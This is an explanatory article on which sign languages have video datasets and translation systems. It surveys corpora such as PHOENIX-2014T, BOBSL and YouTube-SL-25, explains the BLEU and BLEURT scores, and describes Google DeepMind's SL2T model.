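# Which sign languages technology supports, which it leaves out, and what that means for Deaf communities

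## What are sign languages, and what does it mean for technology to support one?

Sign languages are natural languages expressed with the hands, face and body instead of the voice. Each has its own vocabulary and grammar, and a child who grows up among signers learns one much as other children learn to speak. The World Federation of the Deaf, in its *Frequently asked questions*, estimates that more than 70 million deaf people belong to signing communities. For several decades, engineers have tried to build computer systems that read signing from video or generate it from text. They have made much more progress with some sign languages than with others.

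### Independent languages

There is no universal sign language. Deaf people at international events often use International Sign, a contact system with a limited vocabulary, but no national community has it as a native language. Sign languages also do not encode the local spoken language on the hands. Linguists classify the codes that do this separately.

British Sign Language (BSL) and American Sign Language (ASL) are mutually unintelligible, even though the hearing majority in both countries speaks English. The linguist Carol Padden, in *Sign language geography*, describes the two as unrelated. Much of the difference comes from the history of schools. In 1816 Laurent Clerc, who signed French Sign Language, came from Paris to Hartford, Connecticut, to help found a school for deaf children. Many pupils brought their own signing, some from Martha's Vineyard, an island where hereditary deafness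 was common, and others from small towns in New Hampshire and Maine. ASL grew out of the mixture of their signing and Clerc's. When the linguist James Woodward compared modern ASL with modern French Sign Language in 1978, about 58% of the vocabulary matched.

"Unrelated" may be slightly too strong. Axios' *How sign languages evolved* (2024) describes a computational analysis that compared signs by features such as the number of hands and the fingers a signer selects. The researchers found that British and New Zealand Sign Languages are closer to those of Western Europe than linguists had thought, and that French Sign Language had a broad influence on the Western European family. Still, distant ancestry does not help a British signer understand an American one.

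### How signing carries meaning

A signer can convey several pieces of information at once. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2027) reviews both the linguistics and the engineering. Changing the handshape, where the signer places it, how it moves or which way the palm faces can change the meaning. The face and upper body add grammar through signals that linguists call non-manual markers. In many sign languages, raised eyebrows mark a yes/no question, and a headshake can negate a sentence even when the hands make no sign for "not".

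Signers also use space as part of the grammar. They assign a person or thing to a point in front of them and later refer back to it by pointing or looking there. In a classifier construction, a handshape stands for a kind of object. A flat hand might represent a vehicle, for example, and the signer moves it to show the vehicle driving along or parking. No dictionary could list every combination of handshape and movement, because signers make them up as needed. Fixed dictionary signs may account for less than 60% of what people sign, so a system that covered every sign in the dictionary would still miss a good deal.

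Sign languages also differ in which of these devices they use. Nyst (2020) points out in *Sign languages in Africa* that Adamorobe Sign Language, from a village in Ghana, has no system of classifiers for showing how things move and where they are. Linguists have drawn most of their generalisations from Western sign languages with large Deaf communities, and engineers who rely on those generalisations reproduce this bias in their systems.

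### Why nobody knows how many there are

The World Federation of the Deaf says there are "200+ national sign languages". The United Nations' page for the 2026 International Day of Sign Languages cites the Federation for a figure of more than 300. The two figures may be consistent, since the lower one covers only national languages. Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, listed 121 sign languages in 2005, which Padden thought too few. By 2025 it listed 160, according to Voronoi's data graphic *The most used Sign Languages in 2025*. Those 160 range from a village language with about 50 users to Indian Sign Language with more than six million.

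MultiLingual's *Sign Language*, an article in a language-industry magazine, attributes the gap between Ethnologue's figure and the higher ones to dialects and regional variation that Ethnologue leaves out. That can only be part of the explanation. Ethnologue's 160 languages are those with a code in the international standard ISO 639-3, and a language gets a code when somebody requests one. In *ISO 639-3 changes adopted*, the linguist Albert Bickford announced that the 2008 requests had led to new codes for Panamanian Sign Language, Trinidad and Tobago Sign Language, Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language and International Sign. The Al-Sayyid language, from a Bedouin village in southern Israel, was about seventy years old by then. So the code list leaves out languages for which nobody has requested a code, and it includes International Sign, a contact system that is no community's native language.

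Which languages a cataloguer is willing to count matters at least as much. *Emerging Sign Languages*, by Meir, Sandler and colleagues, distinguishes two types of young sign language. Village sign languages arise in small communities and pass down within and between families; besides Al-Sayyid, its examples include Ban Khor in Thailand and Kata Kolok in Bali. Deaf community sign languages arise when unrelated deaf people come together, usually at a school or in a city. ASL began this way. Padden observes that villagers who share a lifetime of local knowledge can often point towards a place, while signers in a large city are more likely to have to name it.

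Some African cases don't fit this division neatly. Nyst describes urban signing communities in Kano and Bamako that formed outside any school, and a family in rural Mali with three generations of deaf members and its own sign language. Schools have imported other sign languages. One in the Gambia teaches in Sign Language of the Netherlands, and many across West Africa use a form of ASL introduced by an American missionary, Andrew Foster. Signers there have since added signs for local foods, places and festivals, and in French-speaking countries they have adapted the language to French. One researcher calls the French-influenced varieties Langue des Signes Franco-Africaine. Whether they count as a separate language or as ASL is a matter of judgement.

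Home sign is the signing that a deaf person and the hearing people around them work out when they have no contact with other signers. Nyst thinks that many, perhaps most, deaf people in rural Africa are in this position. Cataloguers generally leave home sign out, so a large number of deaf people use no listed language.

Even the boundaries between established sign languages are uncertain. Linguists who study spoken languages often treat two related varieties as dialects of one language if they share at least 80% of their vocabulary. Al-Fityani and Padden compared sign languages in the Arab world this way, using 165 to 410 signs for each pair. Jordanian Sign Language matched Palestinian Sign Language on about 58% of signs, Kuwaiti Sign Language on 40% and Libyan Sign Language on 34%. None of these is close to 80%, although the countries share Modern Standard Arabic. The match between Jordanian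 Sign Language and the Al-Sayyid language, used only about 80 miles from Jordan's capital, was 24%.

Some overlap between sign languages is coincidence, so these percentages need careful reading. Jordanian Sign Language also matched ASL on about 18% of signs, with no known contact between the two. Many signs resemble what they mean, so separate communities can come up with similar ones. Signers in Pakistan, in Al-Sayyid and in a Jewish community from Ghardaia, Algeria, all have a similar two-handed sign for "fish". Padden adds that determining whether two varieties are dialects also requires evidence about their grammar and about contact between their signers.

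The number of sign languages also changes. A later editorial, also called *Emerging Sign Languages* (2022), notes that sign languages are the only human languages that can arise from nothing at any time. They can also vanish within a few generations, as the sign language of Martha's Vineyard did.

Sudan presents all of these difficulties. The African Sign Languages Resource Center, in *Sudan*, considers it unclear whether there is one Sudanese sign language. A survey of just three states found 150, nearly as many as Ethnologue lists for the whole world. That count is almost certainly too high, because it included home sign and the criteria for separating one language from another are unclear. Still, there is probably more than one, since a 2009 account by Karen Andrae describes several regional sign languages whose users cannot understand each other. The Sudanese National Union of the Deaf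 developed a unified version and published it in a manual, which has not spread widely. A developer who treated that manual as "Sudanese Sign Language" might be building for a standard that many deaf Sudanese do not use.

*Basics of the South Sudanese Deaf Community and the Sign Language* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2021) reports that signers in the south called their language Sudanese Sign Language until Sudan split in 2011. It is now called South Sudanese Sign Language. Signers told the researchers that some signs came from Kenya, Uganda and the north, and the researchers also saw local signs in daily use. Dictionaries from 2010 and 2016 have entirely different signs for the days and months the researchers compared, and people use both sets. Glottolog, an online catalogue of languages, lists South Sudanese Sign Language separately in its *Sign Language* entry but notes that the two wordlists "have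 not been used for lexical comparison". The linguistic evidence does not yet establish that it is a separate language.

### What the technology does

Engineers divide the work into three tasks. Recognition means identifying which signs appear in a video. In isolated recognition, each clip contains a single sign, while in continuous recognition the system has to find the signs in video where the boundaries between them aren't marked. Translation turns signed video into written sentences in a language such as English. Production generates signing from text, as an animated avatar or a synthetic video of a person. A system built for one task does not necessarily perform the others.

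Early translation systems first converted the video into glosses, which are written labels for signs, borrowed from a spoken language (HOUSE, for instance). They then translated the glosses into a full sentence, which was convenient because this stage was ordinary text translation. But people have to write the glosses for the training videos by hand, which is slow and expensive, and glosses leave out much of the signing. Suppose a signer makes the sign for "car", moves a flat hand to a stop, and keeps their eyebrows raised throughout, to ask whether the car has parked. A system that outputs CAR has recognised the one dictionary sign correctly but missed that the signer is asking about parking.

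Many newer systems skip the glosses and learn to translate video directly into text. For that they need a parallel corpus, which is signed video matched in time with written translations. Building one is difficult because continuous signing has no clear breaks, signs rarely correspond to words one for one, and the annotators have to be fluent in both languages. Researchers often use television programmes with a sign language interpreter, which come with subtitles and cost less to collect. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that interpreters work under time pressure, so their signing matches the text only loosely and may not represent how deaf people sign among themselves.

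Before training a model, many teams convert the video into pose landmarks, which are the frame-by-frame coordinates of points on the signer's hands, face and body. Using these points instead of pictures removes clothing and background from the data and makes it harder for the model to rely on what particular signers look like. But any tracking errors, such as those that occur when one hand hides the other, pass into the model. A system may also track the face without using that data. According to the same review, most leading systems still do not treat expression, eyebrow position or head tilt as a separate input.

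### Steps of support

When a company or research group says its technology supports a sign language, it may mean any of several things. It helps to separate support into six steps.

| Step | What exists at this point |
|---|---|
| Linguistic documentation | A dictionary, a grammar or annotated recordings |
| Isolated signs | Labelled video clips of single signs, ideally from many signers |
| Parallel corpus | Continuous signing matched in time with written translations |
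| Trained model | Software that performs at least one of the three tasks in this language |
| Public benchmark | A shared test on which different groups can compare their models |
| Usable product | An app or service that signers can use in daily life |

A sign language can reach one step without reaching the next. South Sudan's first two dictionaries contain photographs of about 200 signs each. *south sudan sign language as a game changer*, by Light for the World, the charity behind the later dictionaries, describes plans to distribute the newest one in all ten states and to use it in training interpreters, teachers and social workers. A person can learn from such a book, but a recognition model cannot learn much from it, because the model needs examples of the signs in motion, made by many people.

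Clips of single signs contain almost none of the grammar described above. They might be enough for a vocabulary game, but a model trained only on them cannot learn how signers build a sentence. A parallel corpus contains sentences, but it may be too small to train a useful translator. Developers of text translation often have tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, while sign language datasets are orders of magnitude smaller.

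The steps can also happen out of order. A team might gather subtitled sign language videos from the web and train a model on them before any linguist has described the language's grammar. The team would then have some kind of working model but little to check its output against.

A good benchmark score is limited evidence that a system supports a sign language. The standard test for translation research uses television weather forecasts signed by professional interpreters in a studio. Models also often fit too closely to the few signers in their training videos. The usual scores measure how closely the output matches a reference sentence, not whether a deaf user would understand or accept it. Researchers have no agreed measure of quality for systems that produce signing.

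Finally, a product has to work quickly, often on a phone, in poor light and against a cluttered background. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues judge that the best models cannot yet produce high-quality translation in real time. Products therefore tend to become possible first for less demanding uses. The review suggests transport announcements as a reasonable use, if deaf experts check the signing. Announcements require only production, and only of a narrow range of sentences that staff can prepare in advance, whereas a conversation at the ticket desk requires both translation and production, in real time, on any subject the passenger raises.

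## Which sign languages have video datasets?

The widest catalogue of sign language data so far, *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026), lists 120 datasets in 35 sign languages. The largest earlier survey in its comparison covered 34 datasets. The 35 languages are 17.5% of the world's sign languages if there are 200, or just under 12% if there are 300.

A map of where the datasets were collected shows the highest numbers in Europe, North America and East Asia. Of the 35 languages with datasets, five have at least five each, 11 have two to four, and 19 have only one. The only dataset listed for Pakistani Sign Language is very small, with 248 clips showing 31 signs.

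These counts are only a rough guide. Ni and colleagues list seven datasets under "Arabic", although the Arab world has several sign languages. They describe South Asia as largely unrepresented, but their tables list eight datasets for Indian Sign Language and five for Bangla Sign Language. They also name "ISL" among the best-covered languages. They had earlier defined ISL as Irish Sign Language, which has a single fingerspelling dataset, but here they almost certainly meant Indian Sign Language. BSL is in the middle group because it has only three datasets, even though one of them is among the largest in the world. How well a language is covered depends on how many hours of video there are, how many people sign in the videos, and what they sign about.

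### The main corpora

The table lists the datasets researchers use most for the best-covered languages and the largest datasets for several others. All contain continuous signing with written translations except AUTSL, which contains single signs.

| Dataset | Sign language | Hours | Signers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX-2014T | German | about 10.5 | 9 | Television weather forecasts |
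| CSL-Daily | Chinese | 23 | 10 | Everyday sentences, filmed in a laboratory |
| CSL-News | Chinese | 1,985 | not reported | Television news |
| How2Sign | American | 79 | 11 | Instructional material, filmed in a studio |
| OpenASL | American | 288 | about 220 | News and video blogs from YouTube |
| YouTube-ASL | American | 984 | more than 2,500 | YouTube videos on any subject |
| BOBSL | British | 1,467 | 39 | BBC programmes with an interpreter |
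| Auslan-Daily | Australian | 45 | 49 in one part, 18 in the other | Daily communication and news |
| iSign | Indian | 252 | not reported | Web videos and news |
| SRF23 | Swiss German | 437 | not reported | Television broadcasts |
| AUTSL | Turkish | 21 | 43 | 226 single signs |

PHOENIX-2014T, the standard translation test, is the smallest of these. It has 8,257 sentences and a vocabulary of 2,887 German words, and its video is only 210 by 260 pixels. Ni and colleagues say it is popular because it is free to download, its glosses line up well with the sentences, and its files have a consistent format. They also warn that ten hours of weather forecasts gives a model a narrow vocabulary.

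German Sign Language has much larger collections. PHOENIX-News contains 486 hours of television news, although only 11 people sign in it. Linguists have also built corpora by inviting deaf people to talk to each other. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list the DGS Corpus, with 50 hours from 330 signers, and the BSL Corpus, with 125 hours from 249 signers. The BSL Corpus has about half an hour per person, compared with nearly 38 hours in BOBSL. BOBSL has far more data for training a model, but its signers are 39 interpreters translating English speech.

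The three American Sign Language datasets show what researchers gain and lose by scaling up. How2Sign contains studio recordings of 11 people, with depth data and three-dimensional body models as well as ordinary video. OpenASL has more than three times as many hours and twenty times as many signers because it uses existing web videos. YouTube-ASL is larger still, with a vocabulary of 60,000 English words, but its videos vary in quality and have no depth or pose data. Chinese Sign Language datasets have grown in a similar way. CSL-Daily has glosses and carefully matched sentences from ten people recorded in a laboratory, while CSL-News has about 86 times as many hours, all from broadcast news.

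Datasets of single signs also trade off the number of signs against the number of examples of each. AUTSL has 38,336 clips of 226 signs in Turkish Sign Language, or about 170 clips per sign. *Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings* (2026) describes the Indian dataset CISLR as having 4,765 words with one dictionary video each, plus 2,285 further videos for testing. A system can look up a sign in such a collection, but one example doesn't show how people differ in making it. ASL datasets offer many signs and many examples of each. ASL Citizen alone contains 83,399 clips of 2,731 signs, which 52 people recorded in their own homes.

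Some of these datasets are also limited in subject matter. BosphorusSign22k, another Turkish set, has 744 signs, mostly for health and finance, from six signers. For Swiss German Sign Language, the SMILE dataset covers 100 signs. Australian Sign Language (Auslan) has one of the largest datasets of isolated signs, MM-WLAuslan, with 282,900 clips of 3,215 signs from 73 people. Ni and colleagues give its length as about 2,500 hours, but the average clip of a single sign would then last half a minute, so the figure is probably wrong or counts something else.

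### How the hours divide between languages

The survey's tables leave out the largest multilingual corpus, *YouTube-SL-25* (Tanzer and Zhang, 2025). It contains 3,207 hours of captioned signing from 39,197 YouTube videos, which Tanzer and Zhang, both at Google DeepMind, found through text tags and checked mostly by channel. They also recorded the largest earlier parallel corpus for each language, which makes their paper the best single basis for comparing languages, although the YouTube data reflect who posts captioned video as well as who signs.

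For many languages, the largest other source is JWSign, a collection of Bible translations. Newer collections exceed some of the figures Tanzer and Zhang recorded. *The TUB Sign Language Corpus Collection* (Avramidis, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,391 hours of video in 12 sign languages, mainly from interpreted news, parliamentary sessions and government announcements. The paper also describes CORLSE, a corpus of more than 380 hours from over 200 deaf signers across Spain. The table below uses these newer figures where they are larger and adds Chinese and Costa Rican sign languages, which YouTube-SL-25 lacks.

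| Sign language | Hours in YouTube-SL-25 | Largest other parallel corpus, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| American | 1,394 | YouTube-ASL, 984 (already part of the 1,394) |
| International Sign | 285 | none |
| Indian | 209 | iSign, 252 |
| Polish | 137 | JWSign, 61 |
| German | 108 | TUB collection, 529 |
| Brazilian | 101 | JWSign, 211 |
| British | 74 | BOBSL, 1,467 |
| Australian | 67 | Auslan-Daily, 45 |
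| Japanese | 62 | JWSign, 67 |
| Colombian | 37 | JWSign, 128 |
| Spanish | 36 | CORLSE, 380 |
| Pakistani | 25 | none |
| Turkish | 18 | E-TSL, 24 |
| Swiss German | 18 | SRF23, 437 |
| Icelandic | 11 | none |
| Indonesian | 9 | JWSign, 30 |
| Jordanian | 9 | none |
| Mexican | 4 | JWSign, 184 |
| Peruvian | 2 | TUB collection, 270 |
| Estonian | 1 | JWSign, 1 |
| Chinese | 0 | CSL-News, 1,985 |
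| Costa Rican | 0 | TUB collection, 197 |

American Sign Language (ASL) accounts for about 43% of the hours in YouTube-SL-25. ASL and Indian Sign Language together make up half of the corpus, and International Sign, the other entry in the top three, brings the total to about 59%.

The channels are divided even more unevenly. ASL has 2,523 of the 3,072, or 82%. Indian Sign Language has 209 hours from eight channels, and all 25 hours of Pakistani Sign Language come from one. A model trained on a single channel may learn that channel's signers and favourite topics more than the language. Some of this imbalance comes from the method. Tanzer and Zhang included all of YouTube-ASL, which has many small channels, but concentrated on larger channels when they searched for other languages. They acknowledge that their search captured most of the hours but missed many small channels.

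Chinese Sign Language is missing from YouTube-SL-25, but in the third column, CSL-News alone has more hours than all the American Sign Language video on Tanzer and Zhang's list. BSL has a modest amount of video on YouTube but well over a thousand hours from the BBC, in BOBSL. (Tanzer and Zhang put BOBSL at 1,660 hours, but both Ni and colleagues and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give 1,467.) For German Sign Language, the TUB collection and PHOENIX-News would come to about a thousand hours if none of their broadcasts overlap. Chinese, American, British and German Sign Language therefore have roughly a thousand hours or more each, and Ni and colleagues name these four as the field's main focus. Swiss German, Indian, Spanish and Brazilian sign languages come next, with a few hundred hours each.

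Latin American sign languages have more video data than YouTube-SL-25 includes. Avramidis and colleagues describe their corpora for eight of these languages as the first consistent ones of continuous signing, which is too strong a claim for Argentinian Sign Language because it already had a 22-hour translation dataset, LSA-T, in 2022. Their collection has 270 hours for Peru, compared with two in YouTube-SL-25. It also has 197 hours for Costa Rica, but those videos have only about 100 subtitles per hour, compared with more than 1,300 for Peru, so much of the Costa Rican signing probably has no translation.

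Tanzer and Zhang's list includes no African sign languages. They also note large gaps in Central, West and Southeast Asia. AfriSign, another source of Bible translations, covers some African sign languages, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues put its total at 60 hours across all of them.

### When does a language count as covered?

YouTube-SL-25 contains video in at least 55 sign languages, but Tanzer and Zhang named it after the 25 that have at least 15 hours each. International Sign also meets that threshold, bringing the total to 26 entries. Fifteen hours is roughly the size of the smallest datasets that other researchers had released for individual languages. Tanzer and Zhang still consider it extremely little, and it is about 1% of the amount they have for ASL.

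The remaining 29 languages share about 175 hours, an eighth of the total for American Sign Language. Finnish Sign Language falls just below the threshold with 14 hours, while Danish and Estonian sign languages have one hour each. Including these languages in the dataset's name would have more than doubled the advertised number of languages while adding about 5% to the data. Tanzer and Zhang wanted to avoid "representation washing", a term they take from work on written languages for counting a language as supported when its share of the data is too small to matter.

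*SignVerse-2M* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) converts the YouTube-SL-25 videos into pose landmarks, and its subtitle includes the phrase "55+ Sign Languages". The paper plots the hours for each language and calls the uneven distribution a core property of the corpus. But the two titles use different counts for the same videos, so someone who read only the titles would wrongly think that coverage had doubled between 2025 and 2026.

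No fixed threshold can determine whether a language has enough data, because the amount needed depends on the task and on how varied the sources are. Fifteen hours of video from one channel is less useful than fifteen hours from thirty people. With a threshold, developers at least have to state how much data they have for each language they claim to support.

### Hours per signer

Hours of video per user is one measure of how fairly the data is distributed. By this measure, YouTube-SL-25 has about 80 times as much ASL as Indo-Pakistani Sign Language, a name for the signing of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Ethnologue estimates that ASL has about 460,000 users and Indo-Pakistani Sign Language has 6.3 million. The dataset has 1,394 hours of ASL, or about 3,000 hours per million users, and 234 hours of Indian and Pakistani signing, or about 37 per million.

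The population figures are very crude. Definitions of a signer vary, and for most sign languages nobody has made a concrete estimate. Some writers give the 6.3 million figure for Indian Sign Language alone, others for the whole Indo-Pakistani group, and linguists disagree about whether that group is one language. The American figure could easily be too low, but even if there were five times as many ASL signers as Ethnologue estimates, they would still have about 16 times as much video per person as Indian signers. Adding the 252 hours of iSign to the Indian total would roughly halve the gap, if none of its videos are already in YouTube-SL-25.

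Other large signing communities have even less video. YouTube-SL-25 has no entry for Egyptian Sign Language, although Ethnologue's estimate of its users, 474,000, is slightly higher than the one for ASL. The dataset has nine hours of Indonesian Sign Language, which has an estimated 810,000 users.

Hours of video per signer measure how evenly researchers have spread their effort, but a small community can have many hours per signer and still have too little data to train a model. A translation model for Icelandic Sign Language needs about as many examples as one for ASL, even though far fewer people use the language.

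### What researchers can actually obtain

Many of these datasets are hard to get, and some no longer exist in usable form. Ni and colleagues note that CSL-Daily and BOBSL require a data agreement or institutional approval. Each researcher has to apply for BOBSL individually. PHOENIX-News is available only by contacting its authors. Such conditions can protect the people whose faces are visible in the videos, but they also exclude researchers who don't belong to a suitable institution.

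*SignRAG* (2026) tests a translation system on American, Chinese and German Sign Language data. Its developers wanted to know whether their method would scale to a corpus of a million sentences. BOBSL, with 1.2 million, was the obvious candidate, but they had no access to it and left the question open.

Other datasets, such as YouTube-ASL and YouTube-SL-25, are only lists of video identifiers, so anyone who wants the videos has to download them from YouTube. Videos that their owners have deleted, or blocked in the downloader's country, are unavailable. *SignRAG* reports obtaining 434,953 of the 530,161 samples in YouTube-ASL, about 82%, because many of the links had died. Two teams that download the same corpus a year apart may therefore train on different data, which makes their results harder to compare. Older collections can also disappear altogether, as with SIGNUM, a German corpus with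 55 hours from 25 signers that is no longer accessible, according to Ni and colleagues.

The TUB collection is also a catalogue of links, because its compilers were not free to redistribute much of the material. Avramidis and colleagues checked each video's licence and wrote to the creators, most of whom gave additional permission. Some allowed research use only if the team first reduced the video to landmarks.

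*SignVerse-2M* partly solves this problem. Fang and colleagues took about five months, using more than 80 graphics processors, to extract landmarks from the YouTube videos, and they released the landmarks with the subtitles. Other teams can now train on them without downloading the original videos, and the landmarks will remain available if a video disappears. However, the conversion loses some information, and the tracking software reported an average confidence of 0.97 for the face but only 0.65 for the hands, which carry much of the meaning.

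Recordings of the smallest sign languages are often in linguists' archives, outside the usual machine-learning catalogues. CLARIN's *Sign Language Resources*, a directory from a European network of language archives, lists nearly 36 hours of Adamorobe Sign Language from Ghana and 32 hours of Dogon Sign Language from Mali. Each collection has more hours than YouTube-SL-25 has for Turkish Sign Language, but access to both is restricted.

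Even an open archive may contain little that a translation system can use. The Kata Kolok Corpus, from the Balinese village mentioned earlier, has 63.5 hours of video under a licence that allows non-commercial use, but less than four hours have translations into English and Indonesian. It is unusually rich documentation of a village language, but would fall well short of Tanzer and Zhang's 15-hour threshold for a parallel corpus. A second corpus follows deaf and hearing children as they learn Kata Kolok. Its owners keep it closed because the children are vulnerable, which is a good reason to restrict access.

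### New datasets in 2026

The figure of 35 languages was already incomplete when the survey came out. *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Mexican Sign Language corpus with 90,000 samples of 570 words, from 150 signers in three regions. The only Mexican dataset in the survey has 3,000 samples of 30 signs. The same paper mentions a Kenyan Sign Language dataset of 20,000 videos, which the survey does not list. *SyriSign* (March 2026) added Syrian Arabic Sign Language, with 1,500 clips of 150 signs chosen for translating local news. The clips total three hours at most, and only two people recorded each sign.

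Since June, two more languages with little data have gained video datasets. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* (2026) uses videos from an online dictionary with roughly 13,000 signs and phrases. The videos feature 33 signers but include few clips of any one sign, whereas comparable American datasets average between 25 and 57 clips per sign. *Isharah-Selfie* (2026) provides 12.5 hours of Saudi Sign Language from 16 people who signed with one hand, as they would while holding a phone in the other. The dataset is still small, but it contains continuous sentences, which most new datasets for languages with little data lack.

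Well-covered languages also continue to get new data. In October 2026, *ReSCUE* (2026) introduced CSL-Story, a collection of fairy tales in Chinese Sign Language from a social media platform, with subtitles that software read off the screen. Its developers say they made it because continuous Chinese signing was in short supply. Chinese Sign Language already had 1,985 hours of news, but they needed long, unbroken stories to test live translation, and there were too few of those.

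## Which sign languages have translation systems, and how good are they?

Google DeepMind has trained one translation model on more than 50 sign languages, but the public can use it only for American Sign Language (ASL). Across the field, research teams have trained models on many languages but test most of these models on only a few, and companies have made products for fewer still. The models' quality is also hard to compare, because researchers test each language on different material and the usual scores can be badly misleading.

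### From video to text

In the 1990s, researchers often recorded signing with sensor gloves. Gloves measure hand movements precisely but do not capture the face or body. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues add that the gloves were intrusive and unsuitable for use outside the laboratory. Current systems use ordinary video.

Translation systems first reduce each video frame to a list of numbers. Some pass the frame through an image-recognition network and keep its output. Others run tracking software and keep only the pose landmarks. Either way, a five-second clip at 30 frames per second becomes a sequence of 150 lists.

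A neural network called an encoder then recalculates the numbers for each frame using those from the rest of the clip. The system needs this context because two signs may differ only in how the hand moves, so one frame is rarely enough to identify a sign. In principle, this also lets the system connect a pointing gesture with the person the signer assigned to that spot earlier, but only if that assignment is in the same clip.

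A second network, the decoder, writes the translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, based on the encoded video and the words already written. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(sentence | video) = P(word 1 | video) × P(word 2 | word 1, video) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, video) × …

Developers train the system on clips paired with human translations, adjusting both networks to make those translations more probable. Many teams start with a decoder that has already learned a written language from large amounts of text. Otherwise the decoder would have to learn English or German grammar from the few thousand sentences in a typical sign language dataset.

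This shortcut can hide errors, because a decoder that has learned English well will produce fluent English even when it gets little usable information from the video. A fluent sentence is therefore no evidence that the system has translated the signing correctly. Google DeepMind had to work specifically on stopping its model from producing text when nobody was signing.

Systems can use glosses in two ways. Older systems output glosses first and then translate them into a sentence. Others use glosses only during training, when the encoder learns to predict the gloss for each sign as well as to help the decoder translate. The glosses give the encoder more detailed guidance than a sentence alone. Gloss-free systems learn only from pairs of videos and sentences.

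Systems trained with glosses often get higher scores on the standard tests. Ni and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the tests, which use narrow subject matter and come with plenty of glossed video, rather than to glosses being a better way to represent signing. They also list one system, TwoStream-SLT, as both gloss-based and gloss-free, which makes the comparison between the two groups less clear. Their table of recognition results gives its error rate in identifying glosses, which suggests that its developers trained it on them.

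For most sign languages, developers can't train on glosses because nobody has glossed enough video, and many of these languages have no agreed convention for writing glosses. Gloss-free training is the only realistic way to build translation systems for them, even if the systems score somewhat lower.

### How BLEU and BLEURT work

BLEU, the most common translation score, compares the system's output with a reference translation written by a person. It counts how many of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the fractions that match, then:

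BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. Without it, a system could get a high score by producing only a few words that match the reference. BP equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

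Suppose the reference is "Rain will reach the north tomorrow but the south will stay dry", and a system outputs "Rain will reach the south tomorrow but the north will stay dry". All 12 words match, as do 9 of the 11 two-word sequences, 4 of the 10 three-word sequences and 1 of the 9 four-word sequences. The two sentences are the same length, so BP is 1. BLEU is therefore (1 × 0.818 × 0.4 × 0.111)^(1/4), or about 0.44, which researchers would report as 44.

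That forecast is exactly wrong, but a correct one, "Tomorrow it will rain in the north while the south stays dry", would score zero because it shares no sequence of three words with the reference. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before applying the formula, so a single sentence cannot distort the result this much. But systems still get higher BLEU scores for using the same words as the reference, whether or not they get the meaning right.

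BLEURT, a language model trained on people's ratings of translations, is an attempt to fix this. Given a reference and an output, it estimates how close they are in meaning, usually on a scale from about 0 to 1, which researchers often multiply by 100. It can give credit for "stays dry" where the reference has "will stay dry". However, nobody can work out a BLEURT score by hand, and a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are correct.

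Neither measure takes the video into account. If the reference is a television subtitle that only loosely matches the interpreter's signing, an accurate translation of the signing may lose points.

### Scores for German, Chinese and American signing

The table shows some of the strongest published results for the three languages that researchers test most. Researchers usually measure recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra glosses divided by the number of glosses in the reference. A lower rate is better.

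| Test | Sign language | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX-2014T | German | Recognition | 17.9% word error rate |
| CSL-Daily | Chinese | Recognition | 24.1% word error rate |
| PHOENIX-2014T | German | Translation | 28.42 BLEU |
| FLEURS-ASL | American | Translation | 70 BLEURT |
| FLEURS-ASL, human translators | American | Translation | 13.0 BLEU, 64.6 BLEURT |

The same system, SignVTCL, achieved both recognition results, making about 18 errors per hundred signs on German weather forecasts and 24 on everyday Chinese sentences. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of signers, topics and recording conditions in the Chinese dataset, CSL-Daily. Only the range of topics is a convincing explanation, because CSL-Daily has ten signers to the German dataset PHOENIX-2014T's nine, and they say elsewhere in their survey that its laboratory footage has little variety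 in its backgrounds. The lower German error rate therefore probably has more to do with the narrow subject of weather forecasts than with German Sign Language being easier to recognise than Chinese.

The translation scores are even easier to misread, because BLEU doesn't measure general translation skill. A system called TextCTC-SLT scored 28.42 BLEU on the German weather forecasts, more than twice the 13.0 that people scored when translating FLEURS-ASL's signing into English.

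The gap exists mainly because weather forecasters describe rain, wind and temperature in much the same phrases every evening. A decoder trained on these forecasts can match many word sequences in the reference translation by writing a typical forecast, even when it has missed some of the signs.

FLEURS-ASL has sentences on subjects as different as income tax, rugby and feathered dinosaurs. A good translator can phrase each one in many ways, but BLEU penalises any wording that differs from the reference. The target language also affects the score, because German joins words into long compounds that English writes separately, which changes the number of word sequences available to match. BLEU is useful for comparing two systems on the same test, but it cannot show that translation is better for German Sign Language than for ASL.

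FLEURS-ASL is a more demanding test in other ways too. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters signed an existing set of sentences in ASL, spending five to six hours preparing for each hour of signing. The sentences had already been translated into about 200 written languages, and ASL was the first sign language added, so researchers can test translation from ASL into languages other than English. The careful preparation makes the signing reliable as a test, but the signing began as written text, so a good score does not show how well a system would follow a conversation between friends.

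Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues similarly find that, across the field, reported improvements are often tied to particular datasets, subjects and recording conditions, and that researchers only partly test for features such as the grammatical use of space. A system might ignore those features and still improve its score if few test sentences depend on them.

### SL2T, Google's multilingual model

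The strongest ASL result in the table comes from SL2T ("sign-language-to-text"), which Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) introduced on 12 August. The model is gloss-free and works from pose landmarks. Software on the phone tracks the signer and sends only the landmark coordinates to Google's servers, which return text while the person is still signing. The phone discards the video immediately.

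Google DeepMind trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data from over 50 sign languages, more than 30 times as many hours as YouTube-SL-25 contains. The company reports that training on many languages together worked better than training on one at a time.

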